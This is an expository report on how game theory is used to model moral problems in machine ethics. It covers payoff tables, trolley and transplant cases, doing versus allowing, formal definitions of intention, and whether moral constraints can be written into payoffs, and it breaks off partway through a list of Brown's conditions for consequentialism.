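# Game-theoretic models of moral problems in machine ethics and their limits

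## Games, moral problems and machines that must decide

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several agents do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in 1944, and economists, biologists and political scientists have since applied it to bargaining, evolution and nuclear deterrence. Machine ethics is the field concerned with building moral behaviour into machines. Mitchell Waldrop named it in *AI Magazine* in 1987. Researchers combine the two when they write down a moral problem as a game and use a rule for solving games to choose what a machine does. This method makes a moral problem precise enough for a computer to work on, but it leaves out whatever a game cannot represent.

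### The parts of a game

A *game form* consists of players, the actions open to each player, and an outcome for every combination of actions. It becomes a game when the modeller adds *payoffs*, which give each player a number for each outcome.

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), two traders, Claudia and Laura, have promised to exchange goods. Each must choose whether to keep or break her promise before she learns what the other has done. The first number in each cell is Claudia's payoff, and the second is Laura's.

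| | Laura performs | Laura breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Claudia performs** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Claudia breaks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Payoffs can measure money, welfare or preference, and a modeller has to state which. Here they measure preference, and each trader cares only about the goods she ends up with. For most of what follows, only the order of the numbers matters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, a player who ranks three outcomes 3, 2 and 1 has the same preferences as one who ranks them 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. When outcomes depend on chance, the modeller needs numbers that also measure how much a player prefers one outcome to another, and von Neumann and Morgenstern derived these from choices between gambles. On their scale, Claudia's payoff of 2 for a completed exchange means that she finds the exchange exactly as good as a gamble with a two-thirds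 chance of her best outcome and a one-third chance of her worst, since ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 0 = 2.

Many economists go further and follow Paul Samuelson, who redefined utility in 1938 as whatever an agent's behaviour shows it to be consistently pursuing. Under this definition, a payoff of 3 means only that Claudia would choose the outcome if she could. It doesn't show that the outcome is good for her, let alone that she would be right to bring it about.

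A *solution concept* is a rule that picks out certain ways of playing a game as its solutions. One of the most widely used is the *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could gain by changing only her own. We can find it by checking each cell of the table. If both traders perform, either can raise her payoff from 2 to 3 by breaking. If only one performs, she can raise hers from 0 to 1 by breaking too. If both break, a trader who switches to performing drops from 1 to 0. So the only equilibrium is for both to break, even though both prefer the exchange they promised. A *social dilemma* is a game in which each player gains by taking an action that leaves everyone worse off if everyone takes it.

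Some games have no equilibrium in fixed actions. Suppose a fugitive must cross one of three bridges and a pursuer can guard only one. Whichever bridges they choose, one of them would do better by switching if the other's choice were known. Nash proved that a game with finitely many strategies always has an equilibrium if players may choose at random, with set probabilities.

The table suits choices that players make without knowing each other's moves. When one player sees another's move, the modeller draws the game as a tree, its *extensive form*, which shows who moves when and what each player knows when moving. Knowledge matters more than timing. If Claudia acts a month before Laura but Laura cannot find out what she did, they might as well have acted at the same time. A table omits the order of moves and what each player knows, so one table can represent several different trees.

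Suppose now that Claudia moves first and Laura sees what she does. *Backward induction* solves such a game by working from the last move back to the first. Laura does better by breaking her promise whether Claudia has kept hers (3 instead of 2) or broken it (1 instead of 0). Claudia can predict this, so she expects 0 from keeping her promise and 1 from breaking it, and she breaks it. The traders end up with 1 each, as they did when they moved at the same time.

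Neither calculation uses the promise, which is part of the story about Claudia and Laura but does not appear in the table or the tree.

### What moral verdicts depend on

Moral theories disagree about whether that omission matters. *Consequentialism* is the view that only the value of outcomes makes acts right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a classic utilitarian, who thinks breaking a promise is wrong because of the harm that follows, not because someone made a promise in the past.

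*Welfarism* is the narrower view that how good an outcome is depends only on how well off individuals are in it. If each person is as well off in one outcome as in another, a welfarist ranks the two equally, even if one came about through theft. Utilitarians usually accept both consequentialism and welfarism, but a consequentialist can reject welfarism by counting knowledge, or respect for rights, among the things that make an outcome good.

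Opponents of consequentialism believe in *constraints*, which are moral bars on a kind of act that hold even when the act would produce the better outcome. In the standard case, Transplant, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs, and most people think that she must not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar constraints forbid an act even when doing it would reduce the number of such acts by other people. If the five patients were dying because someone had tried to murder them, the surgeon would prevent five killings by committing one, and the constraint would still forbid it. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) point out in *Deontological ethics* that some believers in constraints allow that a constraint may be broken when nothing else will avert a catastrophe.

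*Rights* concern the same matters from the perspective of the person an act affects. The healthy patient, for example, has a claim against the surgeon that she not kill him. Rights differ in strength. In an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, a householder has a right that neither the police nor ordinary citizens enter without permission, but police entry takes less to justify.

The distinction between *doing and allowing harm* separates, for example, holding a baby's head under water from leaving a baby face down in a puddle when one could easily lift it out. Consequentialists think doing harm is no worse in itself than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports that almost all their opponents think it is worse.

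### Three uses of a game

Philosophers used game theory in ethics long before anyone proposed running such models on a machine. In a 1954 lecture, Richard Braithwaite became the first professional philosopher to apply the theory formally to a moral question, a problem of fair division. He predicted that it would transform moral philosophy. It has had far less effect there than in the social sciences, but philosophers have found two lasting uses for it.

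One is to explain moral practice. In a 1977 book, Edna Ullmann-Margalit imagined two soldiers who must each choose whether to stay at a mortar or flee from an advancing enemy. If both stay, they hold the pass but are probably injured; if both flee, the enemy captures them; if only one flees, he escapes and the other dies. Their payoffs are the same as Claudia's and Laura's, and each soldier does better by fleeing, whatever the other does. Ullmann-Margalit argued that moral norms, backed by a readiness to punish those who break them, work like chains that hold both soldiers to their posts.

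The other established use of game theory in ethics is to justify moral rules. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that moral principles are those that rational bargainers would agree on, and that it is rational to be disposed to keep such agreements with others who share the disposition. Explaining a norm does not justify it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* points out that a good account of why a norm exists leaves open whether anyone ought to follow it, and that evolutionary models can account for racial status distinctions as readily as for fairness.

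This report is about a third use of games, in machine ethics, where they determine what a machine does. The designer describes the machine's situation as a game, a program solves it, and the machine carries out its part of the solution. This requires a much more complete model than explanation does, because whatever the table omits cannot affect what the machine does. Ullmann-Margalit's soldiers can help a reader understand why armies have norms against desertion even though the table omits nearly everything about war. The payoffs in an explanation also describe preferences that people already have, whereas a designer must first make a moral decision about whose preferences or welfare the machine should count.

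A consequentialist does not have to favour the method either. Most consequentialists hold that an act's rightness depends on the value of outcomes, but leave open how an agent should decide what to do. Many think people should seldom decide by calculating the consequences of each act, because they miscalculate too often. The same could be true of a machine with a poor model of its surroundings.

### Why machine ethics turned to games

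The case for using game theory came from AI researchers' habit of looking for general methods. A better algorithm for planning under uncertainty is useful in every application that involves such planning, because the problem has a general mathematical form. Moral decisions had no such form, so Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) asked in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* whether designers would have to write ad hoc rules for each setting, such as self-driving cars or the programs that match kidney donors with patients. They hoped for a general framework instead and explored two approaches, one based on game theory and the other on training a program on human moral judgments.

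Game theory appealed to AI researchers because it already gave them a standard way to represent several parties with different interests, and ideas such as selfishness, loyalty and fairness apply to just such situations. It also seemed to offer a way past a limitation of ordinary AI methods. Conitzer and colleagues observed that most AI research works within simple consequentialist frameworks, which on their face would endorse harvesting the healthy patient's organs. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) finds the same tendency in reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by numerical reward, because designers who attach the reward to outcomes have in effect adopted a consequentialist account of what is right.

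Yet the 2017 paper called for new, moral solution concepts, because standard ones assume that each player pursues only her own payoff. A designer can let that payoff include concern for others, but Conitzer and colleagues argued that this does not go far enough, because what a player owes another can depend on what the other has already done. In their example, the trust game, one player hands over money in the hope of a return. They also thought that the game tree itself might need additions. The plan they gave their funder, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, was to extend both game theory and the theory of collective choice until an AI system could weigh morally relevant features against one another. People could then check their own judgments for bias by comparing them with the system's.

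By 2023 the lead author, Conitzer, had become less hopeful about the mathematical approach. In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, he wrote that game theory gives strategic reasoning an accepted framework, while moral reasoning has none and seems unlikely to get one soon. He thought that formal treatments of a single ethical issue had better prospects, though limited use, and that learning from human judgments was perhaps the most promising approach for now. He still expected machines to face moral decisions. A car may have to brake or swerve before its passenger can take over. A kidney exchange has so many possible matchings that a committee could inspect only those a program had already selected, and selecting them well requires moral judgment.

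Others have kept looking for a general theory. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes moral problems by the range of beings that count and the amount of inference needed to work out how they affect one another. An agent with limited resources has to trade the range of beings it considers against the depth of its reasoning about them. The paper treats the traditional ethical theories as efficient strategies for different combinations of the two.

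### A test for moral models

A machine that uses a game to make moral decisions can go wrong in two ways. The solution concept may pick the wrong action even though the game includes everything that matters, or the game may omit a fact that the moral verdict depends on. A simple test detects the second fault: *a model is unfaithful if it represents two situations that call for different moral verdicts as the same game*.

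Let *m*(*s*) be the game the modeller writes down for situation *s*, and let *r* be the rule that turns a game into a recommendation. The machine then does *r*(*m*(*s*)). If two situations *s* and *t* are modelled as the same game, so that *m*(*s*) = *m*(*t*), then *r*(*m*(*s*)) = *r*(*m*(*t*)) for any rule *r*. If the right verdicts for *s* and *t* differ, the machine must get at least one of them wrong. A better solution concept will not help, so the modeller has to include more of the situation in the game.

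Claudia and Laura, for example, have promised to exchange goods. Two strangers could make the same exchange and have the same preferences over the goods, but have promised each other nothing. The same payoff table describes both pairs. Someone who believes that promises bind will say that Claudia wrongs Laura if she keeps her goods after Laura has sent hers, but may well say that a stranger who does the same wrongs nobody. For that person, the table is an unfaithful model. A strict consequentialist would judge the two acts differently only if their consequences differed. If breaking a promise damages trust, the outcomes differ, and a careful modeller would have written two games from the start. If the consequences are the same, so is the verdict, and the table is a faithful model for the consequentialist.

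The matching has to be exact, as a pair of cases from James Rachels (1975) shows. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones comes to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels judged the two equally bad and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Frances Kamm disagrees with this verdict because she thinks that if someone's death could bring the boy back, it would be permissible to kill Smith to do so, but not Jones. Scott Hill objects that the cases don't match, because Jones could have drowned the boy or let him die, while Smith had no chance merely to let him die. In game-theoretic terms, Hill's objection is that the two men have different actions available and so face different game forms. A pair like this can test a model only if the modeller gives both agents the same options.

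Game-theoretic models also have difficulty with judgments of people. The older encyclopedia entry compares two merchants who never cheat, one because cheating is not profitable and the other because he is honest. Only the second deserves praise for honesty, but a game describes players by their beliefs and preferences over outcomes, and does not represent character separately. This omission may matter less to a designer who wants only the right action from a machine than to one who wants to know whether the machine will stay honest when cheating becomes advantageous.

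The test therefore has no result until someone supplies the verdicts. In both Transplant and the runaway trolley, one person can act, so that one dies and five live, or hold back, so that five die and one lives. A game that records only who survives is the same for both cases. Many people think that a bystander may turn the trolley but that the surgeon may not operate, so for them the model is unfaithful. Some utilitarians accept that the surgeon should operate if her act stays secret and has no further effects, so they find no failure here and will find fewer failures in game models generally.

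## What a game tree records about an act and what it omits

Transplant and the runaway trolley differ in many respects, so comparing them does not show which missing fact explains the different verdicts. Conitzer and colleagues isolated one candidate with a simpler case. A runaway train will kill player 2 unless player 1 switches it to another track, where it will kill player 3. One innocent person dies either way. Many people, including many philosophers, think player 1 would be wrong to switch the train, because she would be killing someone rather than letting someone die.

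The tree for this case has one decision point and two branches. If payoffs measure welfare, with −1 for death and 0 otherwise, leaving the train gives players 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 0, −1 and 0, and switching it gives them 0, 0 and −1. Swapping players 2 and 3 produces the same tree with its branches reversed. So any rule that uses only the tree, and does not favour a player because of her number, must allow both actions or neither. Backward induction allows both, since player 1 gets 0 whatever she does. The labels "leave" and "switch" on a drawing of the tree are not formally part of the game, so a solution concept gives the same answer if they are replaced with "A" and "B".

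Frances Kamm argues that this omission is a real loss, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She imagines a trolley case with five people on each track. If avoiding harm had no priority over giving aid, a bystander would be free to turn the trolley or leave it. Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must not turn it, and the number of deaths cannot explain why, since it is the same either way. A strict consequentialist would answer that the two options are equally good, so the symmetrical tree is a faithful model.

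### Marking one action as passive

Conitzer and colleagues proposed a small repair in which the modeller marks one action at every decision point as passive. In the runaway train case, that action is leaving the train alone. The mark breaks the symmetry between the actions, so a rule can, for instance, forbid an active choice that kills someone who would have survived the passive one. The mark does not rank the actions, and the passive one can be wrong, as when someone leaves a baby face down in a puddle. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of technical work by Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018), nonetheless describes passive actions as something for agents "to select in order to be ethical".

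It is often hard to say which action is passive, because doing and allowing do not always correspond to moving and keeping still. In one of the encyclopedia's two examples, an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up. In the other, a benefactor phones her attorney to cancel a direct debit and a child starves as a result. She seems to let the child die, although she acted. Philosophers disagree about such cases, so a modeller who has to label an action as passive or not must take a side.

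Withdrawing medical treatment raises the same problem. A doctor who switches off a life-support machine acts, yet many people would call this letting the patient die. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, proposed that withdrawing aid is killing if the aid was already working, complete and self-sustaining, and letting die if it was still in progress and needed more from the person who withdrew it. On this view, a climber who lets go of a rope holding a companion lets him die, but one who has tied the rope to a rock and later cuts it kills him. A ventilator is harder to classify because it runs for hours without the doctor but depends on the hospital's continuing care. Applying McMahan's test requires knowing the history of the aid, much of which may come before the first move in the tree.

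When a vehicle is already moving, doing nothing can count as doing harm. In Philippa Foot's original trolley case, the agent is the driver, who must kill either one person or five. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander, who must kill one or let five die. Both agents face the same options and the same deaths, but leaving the trolley on course counts as allowing harm only for the bystander. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard describes a driver whose car skids towards a pedestrian and who is too distracted or scared to swerve. He merely fails to act, but Woollard thinks we would still treat him as doing harm, because we see the car as an extension of his body. She also discusses Warren Quinn's case of a train that is carrying the agent to rescue five people and will run over a man on the track unless the agent stops it. Quinn holds that an agent who lets the train continue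 violates the constraint against doing harm.

No one controls a driverless car in quite the way a driver controls an ordinary one. Woollard argues that people do not yet have a settled understanding of whose act it is when such a car stays on course, and that they may have to decide this by convention. A designer who marks "stay on course" as the passive action adopts one such convention before the public has agreed on any.

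### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Even a tree that correctly marks one action as passive does not distinguish harm that an agent uses as a means from harm that is a side effect. Many people think a bystander may switch the trolley to a side track but may not push a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley, even if this is the only way to save the five. The *doctrine of double effect* offers a reason for the difference. It permits an act with good and bad effects if the good outweigh the bad and the agent does not intend the bad ones, either as an end or as a means. The agent on the footbridge needs the trolley to hit the man, whereas switching the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty. Yet both trees have one mover, a passive branch on which five people die, and an active branch on which one dies.

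The footbridge case also involves pushing a man by hand, which alone might explain the verdict. Thomson's loop case removes that difference by having the agent pull a lever. The side track now rejoins the main track ahead of the five, so the trolley will still reach them unless it hits the man on the loop and stops. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, cite earlier evidence that people find pulling the lever less permissible here than when the side track does not loop back.

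The two cases differ in what would happen if the man were not there. Everyone would live in the ordinary side-track case, but the five would die in the loop case. A tree can show this difference, but only if the modeller adds a branch on which the man gets away. If he cannot escape, an accurate tree has no such branch, and the two cases have the same tree.

### Adding causes and plans

To distinguish intended results from side effects, a model must include how each event causes the next. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use an influence diagram, a graph of decisions, states of the world and sources of utility, with arrows showing which affects which. They compute the agent's best plan, then remove parts of the diagram and check whether the best plan changes. They classify the smallest sets of results whose removal would change the plan as intended, and the other results the agent foresees as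 side effects.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a related definition that uses equations instead of a diagram. Roughly, an agent who does *a* intends to affect a result if some alternative to *a* would have been at least as good for her had something else given that result the value it has under *a*. If several results must be fixed in this way to make the alternative at least as good, she intends to affect all of them, provided none is superfluous.

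In the two trolley cases, suppose the agent's utility is minus the number of deaths, so pulling the lever is worth −1 and leaving it alone is worth −5. The table gives the value of leaving the lever alone if one result of pulling it happened anyway. The agent intends that result if this value is at least −1.

| Result held fixed | Ordinary side track | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| The five survive | 0 | 0 |
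| The trolley hits the one man | −6 | −1 |
| The one man dies | −6 | −6 |

She intends to save the five in both cases. She intends the trolley to hit the man only in the loop case, because hitting him is what stops it. She does not intend his death in either case, since his death alone would not save anyone.

The last result depends on how the modeller divides up events. If she uses one variable for the collision and the death together, an agent who pulls the lever in the loop case intends to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and think the coarser model is appropriate for an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. But a machine with a rule against intended killing would pull the lever under the finer model but not under the coarser one.

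Whether a result counts as intended also depends on which alternatives are considered. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is unemployment, but only to impress her if the alternative is a second job with the same pay, which everyone expected him to take. The modeller therefore has to choose a default action to define intention, which again raises the problem of deciding which action is passive.

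An agent's intentions can also cover later moves. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues invented a trolley case with two switches. One person is on the main track, five are on a side track, and an empty track branches off the side track. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, which seems permissible only if the agent plans to throw the second switch too. Judging her first act therefore requires considering her whole plan.

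The researchers tested their model by asking 100 people about a man named Hank who throws a switch. In the 11 cases, each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Participants said whether the act was permissible and whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track. The best-fitting model gave a weight of 0.8 to inferred intention and 0.2 to the difference between lives saved and lost, and its predictions correlated with the answers at 0.97. This is good evidence that people infer intentions from what an agent gives up, but weaker evidence about means and side effects, because all 11 cases used the ordinary side track. The researchers also fitted several of the model's parameters to the same answers.

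In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had a language model write everyday dilemmas from causal graphs, and 100 people rated ten of these in several versions. People found harm slightly less permissible as a means than as a side effect. Avoidability had more than twice as large an effect, with avoidable harm rated less permissible than harm that would have happened anyway. The researchers found no clear effect of acting rather than failing to act, the distinction that the passive label records. All the harms were mild, such as closing a park for renovation, so the results may not carry over to killing.

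### When game theory treats different trees as the same

When game theorists simplify a tree before solving it, they can also remove facts that the tree did contain. A *strategy* specifies what a player will do at each of her decision points, and the tree's *normal form* is a table of all the players' strategies. The *reduced normal form* merges any two of a player's strategies that give everyone the same payoffs whatever the others do.

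Thompson's *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form* (1952) described four transformations that can turn any tree into any other with the same reduced normal form. Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni explain them in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (2019). One swaps the order of two moves when the second mover cannot see the first. Another combines two successive choices by the same player into one. A third adds or deletes a move that makes no difference. The fourth can produce a game in which players forget what they once knew or did. Elmes and Reny argued in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games* (1994) that it changes a game's strategic features, and showed that a modified set of transformations can work without this fourth one.

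Deleting a move that makes no difference to payoffs can remove a killing from a game tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from Frances Howard-Snyder in which Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. Suppose the payoffs measure welfare and both officers fare equally well either way. Franz's two strategies then give everyone the same payoffs, so the reduced normal form merges them, and the simplified tree leaves out his decision. Yet Franz killed the victim, and Howard-Snyder holds that Hans's readiness to step in does not reduce Franz's wrongdoing.

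A causal model keeps some of the information that this step deletes. Under the definition of causation that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, Franz's act caused the death, because Hans in fact did nothing and, with that held fixed, the victim would have lived if Franz had refrained. Their measure of blame, however, depends on how much an act raised the probability of the harm compared with an alternative, so Franz's blame is zero if Hans was certain to replace him. They defend the same result for a similar case, but add that in real life nobody can be certain of such a replacement. Participants in Fränken and colleagues' experiment also judged unavoidable harms more leniently. For anyone who agrees with Howard-Snyder, though, neither the reduced normal form nor this measure of blame represents the case faithfully.

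Battigalli and colleagues study a stricter kind of equivalence, which compares the paths through the tree instead of the payoffs at the end. Franz's two choices lead along different paths, so they stay separate. This equivalence still allows two kinds of transformation: changing the order of moves that players make without seeing each other's choices, and combining successive choices by the same player. Even changing the order can matter to the players, since only someone who moves first can fear that a spy will report her move.

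Combining successive choices can change whether an action is labelled passive. Suppose that, on the track with two switches, the agent throws the first and leaves the second alone, so that five people die. In the tree with two decision points, her last action was passive. If the modeller combines the two decisions into a single choice among three tracks, the only passive action is to touch neither switch, and sending the trolley into the five is active. A program that uses the label could therefore judge the same deaths differently after the choices are combined, a step that game theorists regard as harmless. Philosophers have not yet settled which tree is better. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report Hanna's argument that the promising ways to show that letting oneself do harm is more than merely allowing it seem to imply that it is equivalent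 to doing harm.

### People who are affected but never move

In the runaway train example, neither person on the tracks (players 2 and 3) makes a decision. Battigalli and colleagues require every player to have at least one decision point, so by their definition these two people are not players. Conitzer and colleagues count them as players, but the two enter the game only through their payoffs.

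Even those payoffs have no effect under standard solution concepts, which use a player's payoffs only to work out that player's choices, because these two players make none. Changing player 3's payoff from −1 to −1,000,000 would leave player 1's best action the same, unless player 1's own payoff also included the harm to player 3.

A payoff also leaves out most of what gives the person on the track a claim against player 1. Woollard holds that constraints against doing harm exist because our bodies and belongings belong to us, and others may not normally interfere with them against our wishes. A number for player 3's welfare records how badly he fares, but not whether he agreed to the risk or whose property the train would have to cross to avoid him.

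Some of this can be expressed when the outcomes are sentences instead of numbers. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) develops a logic with an operator for dilemmas. An agent faces a dilemma between several statements if each of her actions guarantees that a particular one of them will be true, and no smaller set of statements has this property. If one action kills Alice and her only other action kills Bob, the agent faces a dilemma between the two deaths. She does not face one if she also has a neutral action that leaves open which of them dies, because she can then avoid choosing a victim. Naumov and Yew proved that a logic of blame cannot express this difference. In both situations, the agent is to blame for Alice's death if Alice dies, because she could have prevented it, and she is never to blame for the fact that one of the two dies.

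The main example has two self-driving cars, *a* and *b*, heading for pedestrians stranded on a highway. Each car can pull left, go straight, or pull right into a bus (bus *c* for car *a*, bus *d* for car *b*). The table shows which vehicles' occupants die and whether the pedestrians die. On the buses, only some passengers die.

| | *b* pulls left | *b* goes straight | *b* pulls right |
|---|---|---|---|
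| ***a* pulls left** | pedestrians | cars *a* and *b* | car *b*, bus *d* |
| ***a* goes straight** | cars *a* and *b* | pedestrians | car *b*, bus *d* |
| ***a* pulls right** | car *a*, bus *c* | car *a*, bus *c* | both cars, both buses |

If car *a* pulls right, its own passengers and some of those on bus *c* will certainly die. If it does anything else, the pedestrians will die, or the two cars will collide, or car *b* will hit bus *d*. These two statements describe car *a*'s dilemma. The pedestrians and bus passengers have no moves in the game, but the logic can still represent their deaths.

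The operator alone treats every physically possible action as available, which is unrealistic for agents who will not take some actions or are not permitted to. Naumov and Yew therefore give each action a cost and each agent a limit on the sacrifice it will accept. They illustrate this with a policy of saving the people in the car first, which a Mercedes-Benz manager described in 2016 and the company later retracted. Here the cost of an action is the number of occupants it is certain to kill beyond the unavoidable minimum, and the limit is zero. Under this policy, car *a* can no longer pull right, so it no longer has a dilemma. The policy also changes car *b*'s dilemma, because *b* no longer has to account for *a* hitting a bus. An absolute prohibition can be modelled the same way, by giving the forbidden act an infinite cost.

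The cost in the sacrifice limit counts only certain deaths, so the policy lets car *a* pull left even though car *b* might hit it head-on. Naumov and Yew also require that every agent always has at least one zero-cost action, so that it never runs out of options. The logic therefore cannot represent someone who will do wrong whatever she does. The operator also doesn't indicate which option to take. In the runaway train example, player 1 faces a dilemma between the death of player 2 and the death of player 3, and the formula, like the tree, is symmetrical between them.

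### Describing outcomes more fully

Defenders of game models can reply that these problems come from describing outcomes in too little detail. A modeller could replace "player 3 dies" with "player 1 kills player 3", or record that the trolley hit a man as part of a plan to stop the trolley. Game theory sets no limit on what an outcome may include, so a modeller can represent any two situations that call for different verdicts as different games by adding detail to their outcomes.

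The reply is correct, but it leaves most of the moral judgments to the modeller. Recording the whole path to each outcome distinguishes Franz's two choices, but the two paths in the runaway train case would still match, and the modeller would still have to say which of them is a killing. That requires an account of doing and allowing, such as McMahan's or Woollard's, and game theory does not supply one.

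Intentions are harder to add because the formal definitions derive them from the agent's utilities. If those utilities already depend on what she intends, the modeller cannot calculate either without the other. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this circularity by using one set of utilities to infer the agent's intention and a separate formula to judge whether her act was permissible. Their model works, but it does more than add detail to the game's outcomes.

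Conitzer and colleagues recognised that modellers may also need to add information about what people deserve. If a player deserves something because of an earlier move in the game, the tree already contains the reason. But if one of the people on the tracks in a trolley problem is a convicted criminal, the modeller must add that fact or start the tree much earlier to include the crime.

Each addition makes the method less general, and its generality drew AI researchers to it. Deaths and money mean much the same in a car crash as in a kidney exchange, so one program can process both cases. But designers have to work out what counts as "withdrew aid that was already self-sustaining" anew in each setting, and two designers with different moral theories would write different games for the same crash. With a single decision-maker, the program would then do little more than return the designer's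 own classification. It contributes more when several agents act at once, as with the two cars, because the result of one car's turn depends on what the other does. But to compare the fuller outcomes, the designer must still decide how much worse it is to kill someone than to let someone die, and whether any number can express that difference.

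## Whether moral constraints can be written into payoffs

A designer has to decide what payoffs measure before she can assign one to killing. For example, Claudia gets a payoff of 3 if she breaks her promise after Laura has kept hers. If payoffs measure material gain, the 3 stands for the goods Claudia ends up with. If they measure welfare, it stands for how well off she is, and the number may need to be lower if guilt spoils her enjoyment of the goods. If they measure what she prefers all things considered, it has to reflect everything she cares about, including the promise.

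A payoff that measures all-things-considered preference can easily take in the promise. Suppose each trader regards breaking her word as a cost of 2, whatever the other does:

| | Laura performs | Laura breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Claudia performs** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Claudia breaks** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each now does better by performing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is the exchange they promised. Suppose instead that each thinks her promise binds only if the other keeps hers. The penalty for breaking a promise then disappears when both break, and each gets 1. The game now has two equilibria, one where both perform and one where both break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the effect of social norms similarly. On Cristina Bicchieri's account, people follow such norms on condition that others do, which turns a dilemma into a coordination problem.

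Claudia can't learn from either table how much her promise should count, because the modeller had to know that before writing the numbers. Once the penalty for breaking the promise exceeded the 1 that she gains by breaking it, the answer was fixed. The game now predicts what she will do. It can also help her act on values she already has, for instance by showing that a conditional promise makes her choice depend on what she expects Laura to do.

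In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected to using one ranking to represent both a person's welfare and her choices. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you feel ill, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and your own welfare improves when the torture stops. If knowing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you act to stop it because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment. A committed person may choose an act that she expects to leave her worse off than another she could have chosen, so a single ranking cannot describe both her welfare and her choices. Sen suggested that people also rank their possible rankings, so that someone can wish she had different preferences or act on a ranking that does not match her interests.

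The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends the single ranking in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), provided that it ranks alternatives by everything the agent thinks relevant to her choice. On his view, someone who keeps a costly promise prefers to keep it, and commitment helps shape preferences. He also denies that choices alone reveal preferences. Romeo, for example, kills himself because he believes that Juliet is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her. Game theorists need to specify preferences and beliefs separately, since a player's choice depends on what she expects others to do.

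Hausman's reading suits prediction, but Sen's complaint still applies to a designer. Payoffs that measure welfare have a meaning before any moral reasoning starts, but they cannot represent a commitment. Payoffs that measure all-things-considered preference can represent one, but only after the designer has decided what the machine should be committed to.

### Restating a constraint as a ranking

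Many philosophers think that such a restatement is nearly always possible. James Dreier described the method in 1993, in a passage that Brown (2011) quotes in *Consequentialize This*. The method is to treat whatever features of an act a theory considers relevant as consequences of the act. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad outcome. Dreier wanted to free common-sense morality from the stigma of seeming to hold, paradoxically, that people must sometimes do less good than they could. Douglas Portmore has argued that any plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart that permits and forbids the same acts. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists Dreier and Peterson with Portmore on this side of the debate, and Brown on the other.

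Moral constraints are hard to write into payoffs because they forbid an act even when it would prevent more acts of the same kind. A payoff that penalizes every killing equally cannot represent such a constraint. Robert Nozick called this kind of scheme a "utilitarianism of rights", because it requires an agent to violate one right whenever that minimizes violations overall.

The table compares three ways of counting killings, with a payoff of −1 for each killing counted. An agent can kill one person now. If she refrains, either five other people will each commit a killing, or she will commit five later.

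| What the payoff counts | Kill one now | Refrain; five others kill | Refrain; kill five later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every killing | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| The agent's own killings | −1 | 0 | −5 |
| The agent's killings in this choice | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If the payoff counts every killing, she should kill in both cases. If it counts only her own, she should refrain when others would do the killing, but should still kill one person now to avoid killing five later. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney thinks that believers in constraints reject that killing too. In his example, someone will certainly tell five equally wrong lies later unless they tell one now, and they still ought not to lie. Only the payoff in the bottom row produces that result, so the payoff has to be relative to the time of choice as well as to the agent.

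Games can represent relativity to agents without any change, because each player has her own payoffs. Relativity to time is harder to represent, because a player normally has a single payoff for each way the tree can end, and all her decisions share it. To get the bottom row, the modeller has to treat the agent at each decision point as a separate player, as game theorists already do for other purposes. Her later self then counts as another player, whose killings she need not prevent by killing now. When many agents follow such a rule, the result can be more of the killings that each of them avoids.

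Brown denies that such a scheme is still consequentialist. He represents a moral theory as a rule that takes an agent and a finite set of worlds she could bring about, and picks out the worlds she may choose. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the agent may always choose the highest-ranked ones available and no others. Brown proves that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

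- *Agent neutrality*: any two agents who face the same set of worlds may choose the same ones.
- *No moral dilemmas*: every agent always has at least one permissible choice.
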